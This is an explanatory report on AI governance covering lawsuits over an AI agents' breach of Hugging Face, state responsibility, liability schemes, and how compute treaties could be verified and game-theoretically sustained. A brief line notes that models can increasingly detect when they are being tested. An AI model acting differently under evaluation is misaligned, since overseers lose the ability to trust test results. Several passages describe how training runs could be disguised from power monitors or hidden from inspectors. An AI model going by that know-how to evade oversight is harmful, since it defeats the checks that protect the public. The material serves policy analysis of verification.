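On 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The lawsuit relies on a Californian law, in force since January, that stops anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law would also apply to a hobbyist who strips a model's safeguards. But it removes only that defence, so a developer can still blame the criminal who used its model.

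LASST accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer crime law, which applies only if the company acted knowingly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI took a compromised tool offline on 5 July and resumed its tests two days later. If that is true, a court might infer that OpenAI knew about the danger. LASST must also show that it was injured itself, which is the suit's weak point. It cites the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the attack. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

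Hugging Face would find it much easier to prove injury, but its chief executive does not plan to sue. He has instead asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. Liability may therefore be a weaker deterrent than it appears, because companies that do business with a developer have reasons not to sue it.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, calling it a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that endangers the public. He wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

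American courts have disagreed about how far public nuisance extends. California courts applied it to lead paint makers, but Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply it to an opioid manufacturer in 2021. A win for Bonta would let governments act before anyone suffers a large loss, but it would not by itself compensate victims.

### When a state answers for a private company

Under international law, a state is normally responsible for what its officials do, but not for what private people do. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the main exceptions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as binding custom. A state answers for private conduct if it gave the people involved governmental powers (Article 5), directed or controlled what they did (Article 8), or later adopted their conduct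 as its own (Article 11).

Control is hard to prove. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that American money and training for the Nicaraguan Contras did not make the United States responsible for all their abuses. A subsidy for the developer in A would therefore not make A responsible for the hospital attack. If B's intelligence service had chosen the hospital as the target and directed the criminal, B would be responsible.

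A state can also answer for its own failure to act if it breaches a duty of due diligence. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the ICJ held Albania responsible for mines that damaged British warships, without deciding who had laid them. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships. It said that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used to violate the rights of other states.

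This principle puts more pressure on B than on A. If C had warned B about the criminal and B had done nothing, C could argue that B had failed in its duty. How much B had to do would depend partly on its resources. But states disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace, and the UN's 2015 norm against knowingly hosting cyberattacks is voluntary.

Country A allowed a company to publish a model, and the company broke no rule in A by publishing it. C could cite the Trail Smelter arbitration, in which a tribunal held Canada responsible in 1941 for fumes from a private smelter that damaged land in the United States. The comparison is imperfect, because the fumes caused the damage directly, while the model caused harm only after two other people acted. The Commission's separate articles on preventing cross-border harm also cover only physical consequences. C's case would be stronger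 if A had known that the model could be used to attack hospitals and had required no tests.

C would then need a court. The ICJ can hear a dispute only if both states accept its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts it for disputes in general. The hospital would probably be unable to sue A in C's courts, because states usually have immunity there. C could still negotiate, or retaliate within legal limits. The Paris Declaration's passage on accountability covers cases "where harm crosses borders", as Government.nl records, but it does not specify which court would hear them.

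States have accepted a stricter rule in space law. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object pays for damage it causes on the ground without proof of fault, even if a private company built the object. The Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million after a nuclear-powered satellite crashed there in 1978. An AI treaty could copy this rule, though a launching state is easier to identify than the source of a model that thousands of people have changed.

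### Harm larger than a company

A company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a company has $50 billion and runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $500 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than $500 million on removing the risk, although removing it would be worth $5 billion to society.

Bankruptcy can delay or reduce compensation even in ordinary cases. Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, sought bankruptcy protection in October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that families had sued the company, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company blamed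 high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities". American bankruptcy law normally pauses such suits, and the families have to compete with other creditors for payment.

| Proposal | Who pays | Effect on deterrence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-style liability with insurance | The operator and its insurer, then perhaps the state | Good if premiums reflect risk | An open-weight model has no single operator |
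| Punitive damages for near misses | The developer, after a small accident | Potentially strong | Courts must estimate a disaster that did not happen |
| Compensation fund | The whole industry, through a levy | Weak if everyone pays the same rate | Careful companies pay for careless ones |
| New international crimes | Individuals, through prison | Strong for deliberate acts | Major powers may not join, and intent is hard to prove |

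The nuclear liability conventions date from the 1960s. They make the operator of a plant strictly liable and protect its suppliers from claims, so victims don't have to work out whose part failed. The operator must carry insurance or other financial security. Normally only the courts of the country where the accident happened can hear claims, and other member countries must enforce their judgments. Similar rules for AI would solve much of the hospital's problem with collecting money abroad.

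In return, the conventions let states cap the operator's liability. Even without a cap, liability can exceed the operator's insurance. Japan set no cap, but required the owner of the Fukushima plant to have only 120 billion yen of cover. Compensation after the 2011 accident passed 10 trillion yen, more than 80 times as much, and the government had to provide financial support.

An AI convention could treat the company that runs a hosted model as its operator. With open weights, whoever runs a copy is the operator, and in the example that is the criminal. The convention could instead channel liability to the original developer, but insurers would then have to price the risk of every future use of every copy. They are already cautious, and in January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Governments might need to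 organise an insurance pool, as some did for nuclear plants.

In 2024, Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed punitive damages for near misses, so that a company pays for a possible catastrophe while it still has money. Suppose a break-in causes $1 million of damage, and one in 1,000 similar break-ins would cause a $500 billion disaster. The company could pay only $50 billion of that, leaving $450 billion uncovered. Dividing the uncovered amount by 1,000 gives $450 million in punitive damages for each near miss.

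This would restore much of the missing incentive, but the award depends heavily on the one-in-1,000 figure, which nobody can measure. The award is also 450 times the actual damage. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, so legislators would probably have to design a different penalty. Courts in many other countries refuse to enforce punitive damages.

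Funds are better at compensating victims than at preventing harm. Since the 1970s, companies that receive oil by sea have paid into an international fund for spills that shipowners cannot fully cover. An AI fund could charge developers according to their training compute or revenue, with a discount for those that pass safety audits. The EU's product liability directive already lets member states create funds for victims of insolvent manufacturers, preferably without public money.

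Prison can deter an executive who would not personally lose much in a bankruptcy. Some supporters of a halt would expand the definition of crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. The International Criminal Court can try individuals but not companies. It usually requires intent and knowledge, so it could not convict someone for a careless release. The United States, China and Russia are also not members. National laws against knowingly hiding dangerous test results would be easier to adopt, and violations would be easier to prove.

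### Whether liability would end open-weight release

Holding developers strictly liable for everything people do with a model could well end the release of powerful open weights. The developer cannot charge more for risky uses, and it gets little of the benefit when a stranger uses the model for medical research. A developer that pays for all the harm but earns only part of the benefit may withhold a model that would do more good than harm.

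Supporters of strict liability can reply that somebody already pays for the harm, and in the example the hospital pays despite having no say in the release. If a developer will not release a model when it has to pay for the damage, the damage may exceed the benefit. This argument is persuasive for a model that lets almost anyone attack a hospital, but less so for a weaker model with large public benefits.

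Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that American courts should apply to advanced AI the strict liability they already impose for exceptionally dangerous activities, such as blasting. To decide whether an activity qualifies, courts consider, among other things, whether reasonable care could remove the danger and whether the activity is common. The rule fits a laboratory that tests an agent able to escape, but it fits the release of model weights less well, because American courts have generally refused to apply it to gun makers, reasoning that the danger comes from how buyers use the guns.

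A narrower rule could apply strict liability only to models above an agreed level of dangerous capability. Below that level, a developer would be liable for negligence and could defend itself by showing that it had tested how well its safeguards survive retraining. Stanciuc notes that Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Such a rule would exempt most open-weight models from strict liability, but how well it worked would depend on who measures the capability.

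Kahn mentions that strict liability might also push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to run the service itself. A national rule would also do little about the attacker in B, who could download a model released in a country without such a rule.

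## Can compliance be verified?

Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others are complying. How well it works depends on the rule. Rules on large training runs are easier to verify than bans on misuse, because a large run takes thousands of chips and as much electricity as a small town, while a criminal can misuse a finished model by typing a few sentences.

### What inspectors would need to establish

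Each kind of rule calls for different evidence. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Rule | What an inspector has to establish | Physical trace | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training scale | Nobody trains above a set number of operations | Many chips, a lot of power and cooling | Lowest |
| Security of model weights | Thieves have not got in and probably could not | Equipment and logs at known sites | Moderate |
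| Testing before release | The developer ran sound tests on the model it then released | Records and the model itself | Moderate to high |
| Ban on certain research | Nobody is developing better training methods | A few chips and some skilled people | High |
| Ban on malicious use | No user is getting a model's help with a crime | Almost none | Highest |

Security and testing are hard to check because a good result proves little. If inspectors break into a company's network, its defences are weak, but if they fail, a foreign intelligence service might still succeed. Similarly, a model that passes safety tests may still be unsafe, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes.

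Compliance with a ban on malicious use is the hardest to verify because malicious use looks like ordinary use. Companies already screen requests to the models they host, and an inspector could check that they do. But nobody can screen what people ask an open-weight model on their own computers. Enforcing the ban would therefore depend mostly on the police.

### Tracking, declaring and inspecting chips

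Rules on training scale are easier to check because inspectors can count chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the work into three tasks: bringing new chips under monitoring, finding existing undeclared chips, and ensuring that monitored chips are used within the rules. They compared eight proposals and concluded that the search for undeclared chips would fail first.

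New chips are the easiest part of compliance to verify. Inspectors would record each one at the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and installation in a data centre. Few companies would have to cooperate. The main ones are TSMC, ASML, and the only three makers of the fast memory that AI chips need, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. If a factory refused, governments could halt its production. Verification could start with export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates independent audits of whether exporters have vetted their customers as relatively established, and suggests using export checks to test methods for a wider agreement.

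Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. More work would probably trace many of the others, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had located the facilities that house only 15 per cent of the chips, though it looked only for large facilities. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

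Under the draft agreement, each country would declare the location, type and number of its clustered chips in a register, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Inspectors would compare the register with the sales records of chip makers and server companies. This works well when the seller is in another country, since a government that hides chips would also need a foreign company to falsify its records. It works less well for chips that China makes for itself.

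Inspectors would visit the largest sites first. Scher and colleagues want clusters above 10,000 H100s under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. Most chips sit in a few very large clusters, so most would be under monitoring early on.

An inspector can easily recognise a data centre from the inside, but it is harder to make sure that nobody adds or removes chips after the visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposes joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves the site. It rates this as highly feasible within two years, since most data centres already have fences and cameras. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also proposes checking the building against its plans for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors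 do.

### Finding undeclared sites

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission, mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten put the practical lower limit for detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. In one test, a program that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above that size and missed all four smaller ones. A cluster of 100 chips fits in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if a government actively hides it.

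The limit of about 10,000 chips rests on a single public analysis, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records might also reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that sixteen H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as twenty American homes. Almost no house uses that much, and most businesses use much less power at night, so a small cluster with its own meter would stand out from both.

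Utilities have found loads of this size before. The Canadian power company BC Hydro compared the electricity entering parts of its network with the amount its meters recorded, to find cannabis growers who were stealing power. Parshall estimates that a typical site used 20 to 40 kilowatts. The company eventually cut annual theft by more than 80 per cent.

A cluster that shares a meter with a much larger customer is harder to find, and inspectors would have to visit many candidate sites. In many of Parshall's scenarios, the number of visits is similar to the roughly 30,000 inspections that the US workplace safety agency carries out each year, which is a lot of work but not an absurd amount. The study covers only the American grid, leaves out sites that generate their own power, and does not address whether governments may lawfully search electricity records this way. For a treaty, China would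 have to share similar data or let foreigners collect it.

### Checking what chips are doing

Inspectors at a declared site need to tell training from inference, which is the ordinary use of a finished model. During training, the chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, and their power draw rises and falls with each cycle.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for tracking this rhythm, even as it drifts, from a single meter outside the operator's control. When operators did not try to hide their training runs, the method detected at least 96 per cent of them within five minutes. It also wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the periods without a large training run. At that rate, a data centre that only serves customers would set off about three false alarms a day, so inspectors would do better to combine many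 readings. Over a full day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the method still detected at least 87 per cent of runs hidden with the best disguise the researchers found. In small experiments, that disguise nearly doubled the compute needed for the same result, and sometimes more than tripled it.

These numbers are encouraging, but they come from simulated power data, and data from a real data centre may be messier. Other equipment whose power use has a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm. Measurements on the chip itself are more detailed, but they require inspectors to trust hardware that the operator controls. Kimpson and colleagues cite a study in which such measurements identified 98 per cent of training, but only 43 to 87 per cent of the hardest cases once the operator disguised them.

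Inspectors could also slow the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than inference, so a company with slowed connections could serve customers but not train a large model. A new training method could weaken this check, which is one reason the draft agreement restricts research into training across many small sites.

Other methods would examine the computation directly. An operator could declare what its chips had done, and inspectors could rerun part of the work to check that the results match. Chips could also be designed to report their own activity or to run only with a valid licence. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it would take two to five years to develop chips whose reports would be reliable even if a capable state tried to tamper with them. Until then, they proposed relying on inspectors with continuous physical access.

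### Whistleblowers

A secret project needs researchers, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might report it. Scher and colleagues propose voiding confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting violations, and protecting informants and their relatives. Governments could also pay informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects as a result of their reports, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Stopping a secret government laboratory might not produce a fine to share, so a treaty would need another way to set the reward.

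| Method | What works today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Sales records and audits of exporters | A worldwide register and a full count of chips already sold |
| Declarations | Legal duties to report | Independent records for chips a country makes itself |
| Inspections of known sites | Visits, cameras and seals | Rivals' consent to admit each other |
| Satellites | Finding sites above about 10 megawatts | Reliable detection of smaller or deliberately hidden sites |
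| Electricity records | Finding unusual customers | Access to other countries' data |
| Power meters that recognise training | Simulations | Trials in real data centres |
| Checks by the chips themselves | Weak versions | Two to five years of development |
| Whistleblowers | Reward schemes and asylum | Safety for informants in closed states |

### How long an unregistered cluster would need

The draft agreement leaves clusters of up to sixteen H100s unregistered. Whether that is safe depends on how quickly such a cluster could reach the agreement's training limits:

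training time = limit ÷ (number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity used)

An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 8-bit number format, and Scher and colleagues assume that a training run uses half of that. Sixteen chips would then perform 16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5, or about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At that rate, a run of 10²² operations takes about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. The last column in the table shows how long the same cluster would need if better methods let a developer train an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute.

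| Limit | What it means in the agreement | Time on 16 H100s | Time for an equally capable model after a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Monitoring begins | 7.3 days | 18 hours |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on further training of existing models | 73 days | 7.3 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on training new models | 2 years | 73 days |

If training became ten times more efficient, the cluster would still take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, but after 73 days it would have produced a model as good as one that used to need that many operations. This would not break the ban, which counts operations. To restore the two-year margin, inspectors would have to register every cluster with more than 1.6 chips. Scher and colleagues mention lowering the cut-off to eight chips, which would extend the 73 days only to about five months.

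The time a tenfold gain would take is very uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold each year, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to fiftyfold. At those rates, a tenfold gain would take between seven months and a little over three years. Aaron Scher's estimate in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also implies about seven months. The threefold annual gain that the draft agreement assumes implies just over two years.

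Progress should slow under a treaty that restricts research. Parshall uses an estimate of 50 per cent a year, at which rate a tenfold gain would take almost six years. Small clusters may also benefit less than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the past decade's gain appears only in large training runs. For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the improvement over ten years may have been only twentyfold, compared with an earlier general estimate of 22,000-fold. This offers limited reassurance because the agreement's limits are at least a million times higher than those runs. Ho calculates from the same study that efficiency at 10²³ FLOP improved about 2.2-fold a year, but notes that this figure relies on extrapolating from much smaller experiments.

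By the same formula, though, a large data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass the 10²⁴ limit in under three hours. Inspectors who visited once a month would find out only afterwards, so monitoring at large sites has to be continuous.

A higher limit would be much easier to check. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP. A hidden site would need about 16,000 H100s to reach that limit in two years, and satellites can usually detect a site that large. But a limit this high would also let anyone train models with a thousand times the compute that Scher and colleagues would allow.

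### Checking a ban on research

The draft agreement restricts research in order to slow these efficiency gains, but research is much less visible than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, by Aaron Scher, makes 28 suggestions in four groups. Eight aim to find or discourage secret projects through measures such as whistleblowing, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants and sting operations. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, such as today's AI companies, and include resident auditors, reviews of code and research plans, and signed statements by employees. Five check what monitored chips are doing, and three aim to keep dangerous models, methods and data from spreading. By the paper's own account, five of the 28 are not really verification. Telling researchers about the rules, for instance, may improve compliance but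 does not check it.

The paper assumes that an agreement like the MIRI draft is already in force, that inspectors have found the vast majority of AI chips, and that making the research a crime would deter most people. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative.

Secret data centres are the weakest point, because research needs so few chips. About half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100s to develop, and nobody would have to register even a cluster twice that size. But many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so a secret laboratory would eventually want a bigger cluster. If inspectors review the code for every large run on monitored chips, they have a good chance of spotting a method that nobody has published.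 Scher considers this check one of the most valuable.

Secret projects would be harder to detect if AI systems did the research. Such a project would need only chips and a capable model, with no scientists who might defect or draw attention by disappearing from their jobs. This is no longer a remote possibility, since METR estimates that AI already accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Inspectors could look for forbidden research in what models write on monitored chips, but they would miss research done on hidden chips.

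A government could also use several of these methods, including search warrants, monitoring software on researchers' computers and reviews before publication, to suppress legitimate science or political opponents. Scher acknowledges this risk and is unsure how easily countries could verify a research ban.

### The record of arms control

Nuclear inspections have worked well at declared sites, where the IAEA monitors more than 700 facilities and has over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in place. They have been much less successful where governments hid something. During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme, and they learned how large it was only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997 the agency's board approved an additional protocol that lets inspectors look for undeclared activity, but only in countries that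 accept it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the inspection system took decades to build and still has significant gaps.

North Korea shows that catching a violation may not be enough. In 1992, samples suggested the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared. When the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to inspect two more sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

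On-site missile inspections have a better record. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and each sent inspectors to watch the other do it. Each also kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. They could not enter the plant, but they could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile after that date, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019.

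The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff, many of them in institutes that appeared to be civilian. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. The treaty had been in force for fourteen years before Western governments got a detailed account from inside the programme. It came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the programme's institutes and defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

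The Soviet biological weapons programme gives reason to doubt that whistleblowers would expose a secret AI project. Scher and colleagues reason that even a compartmentalised project involves many people and so many chances of disclosure, but the Soviet programme involved far more people than a frontier AI team and still stayed secret for years. An AI project would be easier to discover than a biological weapons programme if it needed a large data centre, which is hard to hide in the way a missile factory is. Research on a few chips would be harder to detect, like work in a biological laboratory.

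Negotiators have sometimes dealt with this by banning only what they could check. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where they were hard to detect. An AI treaty could likewise start with large training runs and leave small experiments alone. Such a limited treaty would be easier to trust, but better training methods would gradually make it less effective.

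### Inspection and secrecy

An inspector who can tell what a company's chips are doing may also learn how the company trains its models. Data centres also hold customers' private data, and some are used for military work. Even METR, which Anthropic had invited and which is based in the same country, had to let the company remove much of the best evidence from a public report. A Chinese inspector at Anthropic, or an American one at DeepSeek, would face much more suspicion.

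Governments have some reason to fear that inspections will expose their secrets. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect commercial and defence secrets, and the convention still has no inspectors.

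The simplest remedy is to limit what inspectors can take away. Scher and colleagues would have them read training code on site, under supervision, and leave without any storage devices. The country under inspection would help choose the team for a short-notice visit. These rules protect files better than ideas, because an inspector who is a good engineer can remember a clever training method.

Inspectors could also stay outside, as they did at the missile plants. A power meter can indicate, without revealing the data or the code, that a company is training a model. This is probably the easiest check for rivals to accept, but it cannot show whether the model is dangerous or whether the company tested it properly.

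An AI system could do some of the inspecting instead, reading all of a company's code and reporting only whether it contains a forbidden method. Both sides would have to trust the system, and a company might find a way to fool it. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a similar device for nuclear warheads, which would confirm the presence of weapons plutonium without revealing the warhead's design. They never put it into regular use.

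Owners of AI clusters fear that monitoring equipment supplied by inspectors could spy on them, and inspectors fear that equipment supplied by the owners could give false readings. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all the data that enters and leaves a cluster, without a processor that both sides must trust. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the data, which lets inspectors check later that nobody has altered a declared record. These records would be evidence of what the cluster did, but inspectors would still need other ways to judge whether the work was allowed.

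For military and intelligence sites, Scher and colleagues suggest more automated checks and less access for foreigners. They admit that other countries may consider this unfair. The sites where a government would most likely hide a forbidden project would also get the lightest inspections. The draft's last resort is to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot verify, and it is hard to imagine either the American or the Chinese military agreeing to that.

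## Why have states not agreed, and what would make them?

Inspectors could probably detect a large secret training run, but no government has agreed to admit them. Governments have to want an agreement, and each has to believe that the others will keep it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps separate these two problems.

### Two versions of the race

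Suppose that two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to restrain frontier AI or to race. The tables score the outcomes, with A's score first. All the numbers are illustrative. In this version, leaders think that racing is fairly safe:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 7, 7 | 0, 11 |
| **A races** | 11, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets a payoff of 11 instead of 7 if B restrains itself, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1, although both would get 7 if they restrained themselves. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

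Now suppose leaders believe that any race, even by one state, carries a risk of catastrophe that costs both states 5 points:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 7, 7 | −5, 6 |
| **A races** | 6, −5 | −4, −4 |

If A expects B to race, it still races, because −4 is better than −5. But if A is confident that B will hold back, it prefers to hold back too. This is a trust dilemma, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable.

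The tables differ only in what leaders believe about the danger. If its rival holds back, a state prefers to hold back too once the loss it fears exceeds the 4 points it would gain by racing alone. If leaders also thought that a second racer would add more than one point of danger, each state would hold back even while the other raced.

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. Racing makes strategic sense only if the winner gains a decisive military advantage. But the same assumption makes the race more dangerous, because a system that powerful would be disastrous if its makers lost control of it, and rivals might attack the data centres before it was finished.

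Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how much leaders would have to fear losing control of AI before they would pause. They assume that racing brings a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. For two equally matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to win, a mutual pause is stable under their formulas once leaders think losing control would be about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Above about 8.9 times, a state would pause even if its rival raced.

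That bar is surprisingly low, but it depends heavily on the 15 per cent risk. If leaders put the risk at 1 per cent and racing gave them the same advantage, the 1.6 would rise to about 38. The dispute over which game states are playing is therefore mostly about how dangerous the technology is.

### What leaders seem to believe

American officials acknowledge the risks of AI but give priority to keeping their country's lead. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". He said the talks were meant to keep powerful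 models from terrorists and criminals, which does not require either government to slow down.

In his July speech in Shanghai, Xi called for human control of AI but also opposed "overstretching the national security concept". *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China. China's monthly output of papers on frontier safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, but only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year.

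Shortly before their first AI dialogue in September, both governments signed G20 principles that discourage new laws specific to AI, according to the news site Domino Theory. Governments that expected a catastrophe would probably not have signed them.

Neither Trump nor Xi has said that he fears losing control of AI more than he fears the other country getting ahead, so their public statements fit the prisoner's dilemma better than the trust dilemma. Such statements are weak evidence of private beliefs, since a leader who sounds frightened may weaken their own bargaining position.

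Roussel and colleagues think leaders' fear of AI is rising, and cite opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. But Trump revoked that order within hours of taking office, so official concern can fall quickly. It rose again in 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model prompted an order inviting companies to submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release. The tests mainly concern cyberattacks, so the order is stronger evidence of fear of hacking than of fear of losing control.

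### When cheating fails to pay

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, states can keep an agreement if cheating is likely enough to fail. Suppose that a state gains *g* by cheating undetected and loses *L* if its rival detects the cheating in time, both compared with keeping the agreement. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating fails to pay when the expected loss exceeds the expected gain:

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *g*, which means *p* > *g* / (*g* + *L*)

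In the prisoner's dilemma above, a state that cheats undetected gets 11 instead of 7, so *g* is 4. If its rival finds out and resumes racing, the cheating state gets 1 instead of 7, so *L* is 6. To deter cheating, the chance of detection must therefore exceed 4 / (4 + 6), or 40 per cent.

Fear of catastrophe lowers the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. If a state fears losing 2 points from racing, its gain from cheating falls to 2 and its loss from being detected rises to 8, so a 20 per cent chance of detection is enough. If it fears losing 4 points, it gains nothing by cheating, even if nobody is watching. Governments can therefore make an agreement more stable by improving inspections or by convincing each other that the danger is real.

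Gan applies the same condition to a pause in frontier development, also with invented payoffs. With a gain of 0.7 and a loss of 1.5, the chance of detection needs to be about 32 per cent. That may be enough to deter a calculating government, but a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time, which is poor protection if one success would be catastrophic.

The formula also leaves out several things that matter in practice:

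- Nobody can measure *g* or *L*, and leaders may misjudge both.
- Inspections can produce false alarms, and they can expose secrets to a rival.
- A government may detect cheating and then fail to respond. Koopmanschap and Barten note that their own review of verification stops at detection.
- A cheat will choose the method that inspectors are least likely to notice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore treats the chance of detection as roughly that of the weakest check. If inspectors would find 90 per cent of hidden data centres but only 20 per cent of secret research teams, the relevant figure may be 20 per cent.

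### The compute gap

The United States has about five times China's share of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so applying the same cap on training to both countries would preserve the American lead. That gives China a reason to catch up before signing. If American officials expect their lead to grow, they also have a reason to wait.

The gap between the countries' models is much smaller. According to Stanford's AI Index, cited by Fudan University, American private investment in AI was about 23 times China's. But in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent on Arena, a popular test for comparing models. Washington can therefore see China as a close rival in models even while it sees China as far behind in chips.

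A large gap in AI capability between rival countries has mixed effects on an agreement, but it does give the leader more time to respond to cheating. In Gan's example, a country that is six months behind and has much less computing power needs 12 months to overtake a rival that has paused. With equal computing power, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

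But a gap also makes cheating more tempting for the country behind. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a leader with a 90 per cent chance of winning gains from a mutual pause even if the catastrophe it averts would be almost as mild as one can imagine. The follower wants to cheat unless it thinks losing control would be at least about 3.7 times as bad as winning would be good. Washington's reluctance to pause suggests it either doubts its lead or thinks the risk is well below 15 per cent.

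States can agree to unequal limits. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan accepted a 5:5:3 ratio for battleships. Many Japanese officers resented their country's lower limit, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

### Chip export controls

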